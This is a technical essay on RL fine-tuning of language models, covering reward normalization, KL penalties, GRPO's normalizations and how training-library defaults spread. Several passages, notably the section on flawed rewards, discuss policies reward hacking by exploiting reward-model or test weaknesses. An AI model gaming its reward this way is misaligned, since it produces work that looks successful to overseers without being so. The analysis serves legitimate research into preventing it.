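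Repeated sampling also has limits. If 100 samples contain no harmful response, a tester can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but a model with a 1% rate would still produce no harmful responses 37% of the time. Taking one sample for each of 500 prompts estimates the average failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the model fails 5% of the time on every prompt or always fails on 25 of them and never on the rest. Those two problems would probably need different remedies.

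### The case for a fixed setting

A fixed setting makes results reproducible. A tester who samples once for each of 500 prompts, each with a 1% failure rate, should expect five failures but could easily see two in one run and eight in the next. A developer might then mistake luck for an improvement between two versions of a model. Greedy decoding gives the same result every time, apart from small rounding differences, so other people can check it.

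Grading one response per prompt also takes less work. Taking 100 samples for each of 500 prompts means grading 50,000 responses, which is impractical if people do the grading, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

Reproducibility is a reason to fix and report the temperature, but it doesn't require temperature 0. A tester can sample at temperature 1 and record the random seed, which lets others repeat the run on the same software. Sampling several responses per prompt is also practical for small test sets. Wang and colleagues averaged over 4 to 64 responses per prompt for most of their benchmarks, depending on the size of the test, and 64 responses to each of 30 AIME problems come to only 1,920.

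A developer could use greedy decoding to compare successive versions of a model, and could sample repeatedly at the temperature users get to estimate how often the model fails. If it failed on 1% of samples but never in the greedy run, a service handling a million such requests a day would see about 10,000 failures daily.

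## Reward normalization

The size of the reward affects how much a policy learns from each response it samples. That size is partly arbitrary when the reward comes from a model trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't set a zero point for the scores. Developers have to choose one, and many also choose a scale. Early papers gave convenience as the reason for these choices, but the scale also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty, which many developers treat as a safeguard.

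### An arbitrary zero and a conventional scale

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They normalized the predicted rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. They called this a typical preprocessing step that was especially suitable here because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined".

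They chose the scale for a more practical reason. For the Atari games, they set the standard deviation to 0.05 so they could keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that already worked with the games' real scores. They noted that changing those two settings instead would have had the same effect. They also normalized each reward model's predictions before averaging them, which keeps a model with a wide range of scores from dominating the average.

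Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses to keep the reward's scale "consistent across training". This was a reasonable concern because, in the runs where they kept collecting labels, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, the scale could have jumped at each retraining while the KL coefficient β stayed the same.

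Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, without changing the scale. They give no reason for this step, though it does make the scores easier to read, since a positive score means that a summary is rated better than the average human-written one.

The scale of reward scores is less arbitrary than their zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the predicted preference, so doubling every score would change the predictions and usually fit the labels worse. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarization work of Stiennon's team, training each reward model with four random seeds. The table gives the scores on held-out comparisons, presumably before any shift, with the variation between seeds after the ± sign.

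| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8B | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9B | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The mean reward varied a lot between seeds, but the spread hardly changed. The labels and the Bradley-Terry formula together determine the reward scale, and dividing by the standard deviation replaces that scale with another convention.

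Moving the zero point doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can matter when the training code mixes scores with fixed numbers. Huang and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any summary that didn't end within 53 tokens, because their reward model had only learned to score finished text. With human summaries averaging 0, this penalty is mild, between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. In two of their printed examples, the largest reward model gave the starting model's finished summaries −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher under this rule.

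### How the scale sets the strength of the penalty

Only the ratio of reward to β affects which policy is best, so dividing the rewards by their standard deviation s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by s.

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 and shifted their reward models' scores without rescaling them. If they had also divided the scores by the standard deviations in the table, a reported β of 0.05 would have been equivalent, in the original reward units, to 0.083 for the smallest model, 0.068 for the middle one and 0.096 for the largest.

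The two units treat uncertainty differently, though neither is the correct one. Suppose labelers can hardly tell a set of answers apart, so the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2. A gap of one standard deviation then predicts that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring answer just 55% of the time. After normalization, the same gap counts as a full point, and the KL penalty is five times weaker relative to it. Normalization therefore discards the original scale's information about the reward model's confidence.

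This equivalence is exact only for the optimum. During training, a larger reward also produces larger gradients, which is why Christiano and colleagues mentioned the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam cancel much of that effect by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient, but they can't cancel the change in the balance between reward and penalty.

### Whitening and clipping

Whitening means subtracting the mean of a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Huang and colleagues found that the code from Ziegler's team whitens the advantages and can also whiten the rewards, in which case it adds the mean back after dividing.

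One team trained summarization models with and without reward whitening. With whitening, summaries were shorter, and the GPT-3.5 judge preferred them less often. When the team compared summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening mainly affected summary length.

The formula suggests one way this could happen. The code keeps one reward per token, with the KL penalty at every token and the reward model's score added at the last. Consider a batch of 40-token summaries that haven't drifted from the reference and all score 4. The 40 rewards of each summary are 39 zeros and a 4, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Whitening and then adding back the mean turns each zero into

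(0 − 0.1) / 0.62 + 0.1 ≈ −0.06

Each extra token now carries a small penalty, and ten of them cancel nearly 0.4 points of the original score. If the average score were negative, extra tokens would earn a bonus instead. Huang and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and it depends on how the code handles the empty positions after a summary ends. But it shows how a step meant only to stabilize the scores can introduce a preference for shorter or longer summaries.

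Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested more variants on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. Their plain PPO runs suffered from what they call pattern collapse, in which the policy finds patterns that the reward model overrates. The training loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 ratings didn't rise with it. They tried three treatments:

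| Treatment | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides by the standard deviation of a running sum of rewards | Training looked the same as without it |
| Reward normalization and clipping | Sets mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cuts off values beyond ±δ | Steadier for a limited time |
| Advantage normalization and clipping | Does the same to the advantages in each small batch | Similar to reward clipping but harder to tune |

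Researchers training language models adopted reward clipping from work on game playing. Zheng and colleagues trace it to DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari, and the Atari experiments by Christiano's team also used a standard setup that limited rewards to between −1 and 1.

Zheng and colleagues tried a limit of δ = 0.3, among others. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about 76% of responses reach a limit that tight, so the reward indicates little more than whether a response is better or worse than average. Training was stable for a while, but measures such as drift from the reference kept rising, and the team expected the same collapse in a longer run. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards, but the higher rewards didn't mean better ratings from people. Of everything they tested, only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long.

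The final recipe from Zheng's team normalizes and clips the scores using a running mean and standard deviation, then adds the KL penalty. This order rescales only the score, so the effective β changes whenever the running standard deviation does. The optional whitening in the code from Ziegler's team rescales the score and the penalty together, so their ratio stays the same.

These experiments support normalization and clipping as aids to stability, at least for short runs, but give much less support to the idea that either prevents reward hacking. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, two of the four runs with the smallest model drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference, despite centred rewards and a KL penalty. Both runs did well on the training objective, but their summaries contained long strings of words with no spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred these summaries to human-written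 ones less than 20% of the time. Centring could not have prevented this, because it doesn't change which policy maximizes the training objective.

Clipping is different, because it does change the optimum. If every reward lies between −δ and δ, the tilted formula implies that

policy*(y) ≤ reference(y) · exp(2δ/β)

At δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, no response can become more than exp(12), or about 160,000, times as likely as under the reference. A trick the reference produces once in a billion responses would stay below 0.02%, however much the reward model overrates it. This protection is real, but it requires both the clip and the penalty. It disappears at β = 0, and it weakens quickly for tricks the reference already produces more often. Its drawback is that training no longer distinguishes good responses from excellent ones. Zheng and colleagues didn't test for this effect separately.

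### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, explains the subtraction as a substitute for PPO's value function. That argument doesn't cover the division.

Suppose the policy answers a math problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.33 = −0.38. If four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1.

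The last two columns of the table show the summed sizes of all eight advantages as a fraction of the sum for an evenly split group.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total weight, with division | Total weight, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
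| 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The division raises the hard prompt's weight from 0.44 to 0.66 times the even prompt's, and it does the same for a prompt that the policy almost always gets right. Both still weigh less than the even prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general rule. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Let D be the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely, minus the average direction for the wrong ones. The k correct answers each have an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), so together they contribute k(G − k)/(G²σ) to the averaged update. The wrong answers contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the update is

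σ · D with the division, and σ² · D without it

A common defence of the division is that it keeps the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes it this way, as reward shaping that emphasises the differences between responses to the same prompt. The table partly supports this, because a lone correct answer does count for more. But the division cannot help a group with no correct answers. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick estimated from recorded solve rates that on Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

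### A changed objective or a better step size

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, objected that dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards biases training. The correct gradient for maximizing average reward doesn't include this division, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. They noted that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but that developers usually compute the standard deviation over a whole batch, which scales every question equally. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

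The bias has an exact description when groups are large. Bay and Yearick credit Thrampoulidis and colleagues with showing that, with the division, GRPO no longer maximises the success rate p on each prompt but

2 · arcsin(√p)

This function is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest in the middle. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the objective, about four times the 0.020 added by raising it from 50% to 51%. Going from 98% to 99% adds the same amount as going from 1% to 2%, so GRPO gives extra weight both to hard prompts and to those the policy has nearly mastered.

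Bay and Yearick calculated that, on Big-Math, the division raises extremely easy or hard prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of training on 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled.

"Bias" is an accurate word if the goal is average accuracy on the training prompts, but that goal is somewhat arbitrary because the average depends on how many easy and hard problems someone happened to collect. A developer who cares most about hard problems might prefer the arcsine objective, though probably not for the extra weight it gives to nearly solved ones.

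Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation on other grounds, as a way of choosing the step size. In gradient-based training, a safe step is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Ge and colleagues prove that, close to the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by this standard deviation therefore gives larger steps on prompts where they are safer.

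This gives a better guarantee on training speed than the same method without the division, provided that the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation is highest, at 0.5, when the policy solves a prompt half the time, so the condition holds once the policy solves many prompts much more or much less often than that. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to about 0.19.

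The proof makes the strong assumptions that each question has exactly one correct response, that the policy has a simplified mathematical form, that the gradients are exact, and that training on one prompt does not affect any other. Ge and colleagues checked the last assumption in a real run and found that it nearly held at the start but not by the end. In practice, curvature and reward variance were moderately correlated (0.41).

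The experiments compared three rules: dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing them by the whole batch's, and not dividing them. The batch-wide rule is the obvious remedy for the difficulty bias, since it controls the scale without giving some prompts more weight than others.

- A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K did best with the per-prompt rule. Partway through training, its accuracy on the training questions was about 3 points higher than without division on easy questions and 7 points higher on hard ones. The gap later narrowed.
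- A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder problems showed the same order on a separate math competition, with the per-prompt rule first, the batch-wide rule second and no division last. This was a single run.
- When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems it could mostly solve already, the three rules finished within the normal variation between runs.

Ge and colleagues also tried keeping the per-prompt rule but choosing prompts in proportion to their current standard deviation, so that training stops using samples on solved problems. This stayed slightly ahead of all three rules on the mostly solved set. Once a policy can solve most of its prompts, choosing which ones to train on may matter more than choosing how to scale the rewards.

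The two accounts of the division are compatible. If training on one prompt never affects another, the policy can eventually master each of them, and the weights only affect how fast. Ge and colleagues prove this case most directly. If prompts compete, the weights also affect which ones the policy fails to master, and the objection from Liu and colleagues applies. Their own measurement suggests that real training moves from the first case towards the second. The claim that the division speeds up training therefore holds up reasonably well for small models trained on prompts of widely varying difficulty, but the evidence that it improves the final policy is weaker.

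### The length term

GRPO also normalizes by length, dividing each response's loss by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Because training discourages each token of the long answer less, it favors long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones, because their tokens get a stronger positive push.

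Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although it isn't in the PPO formula. Some of this code predates GRPO. They suspect that the division came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block then means dividing by a constant, which is harmless and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, response lengths differ, so the same code introduces a length bias. If they are right, developers carried this default over from a setting where it was justified.

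Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

The comparison removed both divisions at once, so it can't separate their effects, but the length term is the more likely cause of a change in length. Many people took growing responses during reasoning training as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work, but the comparison suggests that some of that growth may have come from an averaging step.

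### When the reward is wrong

The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues rewarded correct answers to math problems, and the theory from Bay and Yearick assumes that the checker is right. None of them tests what normalization does when the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward, but the formulas suggest that the division could make the problem worse.

When only one response in a group of G succeeds, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64. If the policy can't solve a problem honestly, the only response that passes may be one that exploits a weak test. In a group of 64, dividing by the standard deviation makes the weight of such a prompt, relative to an evenly split one, about four times what it would be without the division. A rare honest success gets the same boost, which helps the policy learn from it, because the formula uses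 only the rewards and not how they were earned.

When scores come from a reward model or a language-model judge, dividing by their standard deviation also magnifies small differences between them without magnifying the KL penalty, as in the judge experiments described earlier. If eight answers have scores between 8.9 and 9.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective β for that prompt is one-twentieth of the nominal β. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where much of the difference between scores may be noise or a quirk of the judge.

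Dividing rewards by a fixed number, such as a standard deviation measured once on the reference model's responses, gives the penalty coefficient β the same strength on every prompt and at every step until someone retrains the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues argued in 2019 that normalization keeps the scale consistent, and that reason has held up well for this form of normalization. Dividing by a fixed number can't make a flawed reward more accurate, but it lets a developer know how strong the penalty is.

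## How default settings acquire and keep their justifications

Most people who train a model with GRPO use a software library rather than writing the algorithm themselves. They supply a model, a dataset and a reward, and leave most other settings at their defaults. One default therefore shapes many training runs, and the note beside it in the documentation may be the only justification for it that users read.

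The best-documented case is TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training and related methods. *TRL v1.0* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports 3 million downloads a month. The number of users is lower because automated systems install the same package repeatedly, but other libraries, including Unsloth and Axolotl, also build directly on TRL's code. Hugging Face noticed that even "a shifted default" could break something for those libraries' users.

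### How TRL's defaults changed

| Documentation | β | Temperature | Explanation of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0.14, early 2025 | 0.04 | 0.9 | "KL coefficient" |
| April 2025 | 0.04 | 0.9 | Zero saves memory but may be unstable in long runs |
| 2026 | 0 | 1.0 | Recent studies and common practice |

In version 0.14 of Hugging Face's TRL library, the *GRPO Trainer* documentation page gave no reason for the default β of 0.04. The number probably came from *DeepSeekMath*, which used the same β and the same learning rate. TRL's defaults were smaller than DeepSeek's for the number of responses per prompt (8 instead of 64) and the maximum response length (256 tokens instead of 1,024). Hugging Face later lost track of the value's source. A note in its index of papers wrongly states that *DeepSeekMath* doesn't specify its hyperparameters, and gives the β of 0.001 from DeepSeek-R1 instead.

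A TRL maintainer gave a fuller defence of the penalty in response to a proposal to save memory. In *GRPO - Do not load reference model when beta == 0* (2025), ingambe, a volunteer contributor, proposed that TRL stop loading the reference model for users who had already set β to zero. This would not change their results. Quentin Gallouédec, the maintainer who had contributed TRL's GRPO code, asked for a reference showing that training without the penalty could work. The contributor answered with a 15-minute run on eight graphics cards, using a toy reward for responses of about 20 characters. Gallouédec replied that a rising reward was to be expected, and that the penalty keeps the policy close to the pretrained model, "ensuring stability, safety, and generalization".

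Gallouédec cited no source for those three benefits but asked for a suitable test, a long run with a real dataset and reward, judged by reading the model's responses. The contributor trained a half-billion-parameter model on math problems, got the expected results and wrote, "I cannot run larger experiments." Another user pointed to SimPO, which also uses no reference model. A second maintainer thought the option could be useful when training data is limited, and Gallouédec merged the change ten days after the proposal.

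Ten days later, a user reported that gradients had exploded in runs at β = 0, and that a β of 0.001 was enough to prevent it. Gallouédec had suspected that long runs might behave unexpectedly and suggested a warning. By April, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* included a warning, in the user's words, that training at β = 0 "may be numerically unstable for long training runs".

Hugging Face's own experiments soon suggested the opposite. In *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), lewtun trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 math problems. With a KL penalty, responses became extremely long midway through training, and replacing the reference with the current policy every 100 steps reduced the problem. Training was more stable still without a penalty, although lewtun had expected removing it to make runaway responses more likely. Most of the runs with a penalty used a β of 0.001, the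 same strength that had rescued the other user's training. GRPO's k3 estimator is again a possible cause of the instability.

A week later, lewtun recommended β = 0 "to save memory and encourage exploration". In another run at β = 0, the training reward rose while scores on two outside math tests improved and then fell. lewtun thought the likely cause was a mismatch between the training problems and the tests. Removing easy problems and switching to problems chosen for competition math each helped, which supports that explanation. But there was no matching run with a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the decline.

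By version 0.22.1, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gave the default β as zero. It explained that several recent studies had shown the penalty was "not essential for training with GRPO", and that leaving it out had become "common practice". By 2026, the description of β also no longer included the warning about long runs.

Hugging Face raised TRL's default temperature from 0.9 to 1.0 without explaining why. It kept the same description of the setting, that higher values make responses more random. In April 2025, TRL also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position, a limit that is off in the 2026 defaults. Together, the two changes make the samples follow the policy's own probabilities. That would be a good reason for both, but users can't tell from the temperature setting's description whether it was the actual reason.

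### Citations and common practice

Hugging Face justified dropping the penalty by citing *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *DAPO* and the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO. Only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested the removal, and it used PPO, so its result is indirect evidence about GRPO. Hugging Face also had lewtun's experiments, which were more relevant because they used GRPO and TRL itself, but it didn't mention them in its explanation.

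"Common practice" fairly describes how many reasoning teams trained in 2025, but it is a partly circular reason for a default. Everyone who accepts TRL's default makes the practice more common, whether or not they have thought about the penalty, and the next developer can then cite that practice to justify the default.

Unsloth's developers relied on a citation even more heavily. Their version of DAPO briefly set β to zero automatically, overriding the user's choice, because the DAPO paper recommended it. The paper hadn't tested its argument for that setting. The developers later let users keep their own value and displayed a warning about the recommendation instead.

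Developers also draw different conclusions from the same paper. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* (2026) cites the Dr. GRPO paper's objections to dividing by response length and by the group's standard deviation. Hugging Face dropped the division by response length but kept the division by the standard deviation, noting that it may bias training. Thinking Machines' *rl hyperparams*, part of the documentation for a commercial training service, cites the same paper and leaves out the division by the standard deviation, adding "We intentionally omit this".

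The KL penalty isn't settled either. Thinking Machines also sets it to zero by default, but suggests 0.05 as a good starting point for users who want a penalty. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* leaves the penalty off by default, but its instructions for GRPO include turning it on with a coefficient of 0.001. These values are hard to compare across reward scales and estimators.

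### Copied code

Some settings spread through reused code, without anyone arguing for them. The RLHF Book lecture traces the controller that adjusted β from the 2019 code by Ziegler's team into TRL, where it remained until version 0.11.4. The release notes for version 0.12, reproduced in Safety's *Trl*, record that a newer PPO trainer replaced the old one, and the controller probably disappeared in that rewrite. Its original purpose was to make runs with different random seeds comparable, which was still needed after the rewrite.

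EasyDeL, an independent library for training language models, probably copied its β for GRPO from an old version of TRL. EasyDeL's GRPO settings included a β of 0.04, a learning rate of one millionth, and limits of 512 tokens for prompts and 256 for responses. All four match TRL's version 0.14, although EasyDeL's developers could have taken the β and learning rate from DeepSeek. EasyDeL's description of β was "The beta parameter for GRPO."

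By mid-2026, EasyDeL's *grpo config* listed a temperature of 1.0 and division by the group's standard deviation, like TRL's newer defaults, but it still set β to 0.04. Someone who moved a training script from TRL to EasyDeL and accepted the defaults would therefore switch the KL penalty back on, perhaps without noticing. Users can't tell from the value alone whether the developers kept it for a reason or never reconsidered it.

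Copying can spread errors as well. The first GRPO example in TRL's version 0.14 documentation was meant to reward responses close to 20 characters, but its code returned the distance from 20 characters without a minus sign, so a 20-character response scored 0 and a 500-character one scored 480. Anyone who used it unchanged would have trained the model to write longer responses. The version in the February proposal had the minus sign. This error is easy to notice because the responses visibly grow, but a poorly chosen β is harder to spot because it may only make a model slightly worse.

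An explanation can also remain in place after the setting it describes has changed. The 2026 documentation still describes GRPO's objective as maximizing the advantage "while ensuring that the model remains close to the reference policy", even though the default configuration no longer loads a reference policy.

Removing the reference model also removes a measurement of how far the policy has drifted from it. TRL's version 0.14 reported this KL divergence during training, but the current version reports it only if β is above zero, so users who accept the default don't see it. The measurement is a useful warning, because *RL's Razor* found that this kind of drift predicts how much a model forgets.

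### The cost of repeating a test

According to TRL's documentation, its example GRPO run takes about a day on eight GPUs for a model with half a billion parameters. Suppose a team wanted to test three values for each of five settings: the KL coefficient, the reference model, the temperature, the reward scaling and the group size. Testing all 243 combinations with three random seeds each would take 729 runs, or about two years on the same eight GPUs.

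Varying one setting at a time would take only 33 runs, or about a month, but it would miss interactions between settings, such as reward scaling and the KL penalty. Most teams could not do even these 33 runs on a model 100 times larger.

Teams tend to change several things at once. *Recent reasoning research*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that the developers of the Kimi reasoning model relied on "stacking many tricks", which makes it harder to draw lessons about any one algorithmic detail. A later team that wants similar results has good reason to copy the whole recipe, including any parts that did nothing.

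When someone tests an inherited value, it can turn out to be far from the best one, as Liu, Liu and Cohan found for DPO's default β.

### Two precedents in machine learning

A useful method can have a wrong explanation. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, shifts and rescales the signals inside a neural network using the mean and standard deviation of each batch. They attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift," the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as earlier layers change during training. The method sped up training, and developers of image models adopted it widely.

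In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization improves training by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They added noise after the normalization layers and changed its mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization. Stable inputs therefore couldn't be the main cause of the improvement. The researchers proposed that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so each gradient is a more reliable guide for updating them.

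Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) used batch normalization as an example in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which criticises papers for failing to distinguish explanation from speculation. They objected that the original batch normalization paper presented internal covariate shift as fact without defining it precisely, and that later authors repeated it as established. They approved of the paper on dropout, another training method, which made an even more speculative comparison to sexual reproduction but kept it in a section labelled as motivation.

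PPO is the other precedent. The usual explanation for its advantage over an older algorithm, TRPO, was PPO's simple limit on how far each update can move the policy. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the standard PPO code also contained several smaller changes, such as scaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. In tests on simulated robots, these changes accounted for most of PPO's advantage, and adding them to TRPO made it perform about as well as PPO.

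Some of those details came to language models along with the algorithm, though a detail that was important in the original setting can be useless in a new one. Reward scaling, for example, was one of the changes that mattered for the robots, but Zheng and colleagues found that it made no visible difference when they trained a language model.

Preference training has inherited assumptions as well as code. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it to economics, philosophy and control theory, whose definitions of preferences, rewards and costs differ. A reward model combines these ideas when it turns people's comparisons into a number to maximise. Developers who use the standard recipe accept that step too, usually without separately justifying it.

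### What shared defaults are good for

Shared defaults make results easier to compare. If two teams use the same β, temperature and reward scaling, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the ideas they are testing. If each team tuned its own settings, the one with more computing power would often win for that reason alone. Stable defaults also spare downstream developers unexpected changes, which is partly why Hugging Face now promises to change TRL's main features only under published versioning rules.

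Waiting for a correct theory would also have been a mistake with batch normalization. People could measure the faster training and benefit from it without knowing why it happened. Likewise, Ge and colleagues published their step-size argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation about two years after GRPO introduced the division. Their experiments partly support the argument.

Several researchers were also open about what they didn't know. Gao and colleagues warned that their result on the KL penalty might depend on their hyperparameters, and lewtun recorded an unexpected result without trying to make it fit. Hugging Face tells users that its β differs from the one in the original GRPO formulation, gives reasons, and explains how to restore the penalty. The reasons are weaker than they look, but users can check them, which they can't do for the change in temperature.

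### Telling rationalization from discovery

A reason for a default setting can be true even if it was first given after the setting was chosen, so its timing doesn't settle whether it is a rationalization. It is more useful to ask whether the reason implies a prediction that could turn out false, and whether developers change the setting if the prediction fails.

DeepSeek handled its KL estimator well. The k3 formula was meant to penalise drift from the reference model accurately, which can be checked with algebra, and DeepSeek corrected the penalty when other researchers found errors in it. Gao and colleagues also responded to a test, switching off their KL penalty for the rest of their experiments.

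The defence of TRL's penalty as a source of "stability, safety, and generalization" is harder to judge because it combines three claims. If the penalty improves stability, training should break down more often at β = 0. One user's experience supported this, but lewtun's runs contradicted it. If the penalty improves safety, a model trained without it might, for example, comply with more dangerous requests than one trained with it to the same reward. Nobody in the discussion proposed measuring that, and when the default was later changed to zero, the explanation didn't mention safety. The safety claim was never refuted, but it doesn't seem to have influenced the default.

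Developers rightly kept using batch normalization after its original explanation failed, because they could see that it sped up ordinary training runs. Protection against rare misbehaviour is much harder to see, so a setting defended as a safeguard could remain in use from habit alone. When a setting outlasts its stated justification, it is therefore worth finding out what keeps it in use.

A change of setting can also be misleading evidence of developers' reasons. Dropping the KL penalty saves memory and time, so Hugging Face had a motive to do it regardless of the evidence on stability. A change is better evidence that a reason matters to developers when they accept a drawback to make it, such as slower training or a lower score.

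Testing even a good prediction takes more than one pair of runs. Suppose that a penalty reduces the chance of a collapse from 50% to 10%. If a developer trains one model with the penalty and one without, there is a 45% chance that only the unpenalised run collapses, which would correctly suggest that the penalty helps. There is a 5% chance that only the penalised run collapses, and a 50% chance that both runs have the same outcome and the comparison shows no difference. Conflicting reports from individual users are therefore to be expected, even when the effect is large.

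Library developers could collect some of this evidence from ordinary use. Hugging Face plans to have TRL warn users when a policy is "over-optimizing the verifier" or "drifting off-distribution". Comparing how often these warnings appear with and without a penalty could help test whether the penalty prevents these failures. Measuring drift from the starting model would require TRL to load a reference model again, at least occasionally.
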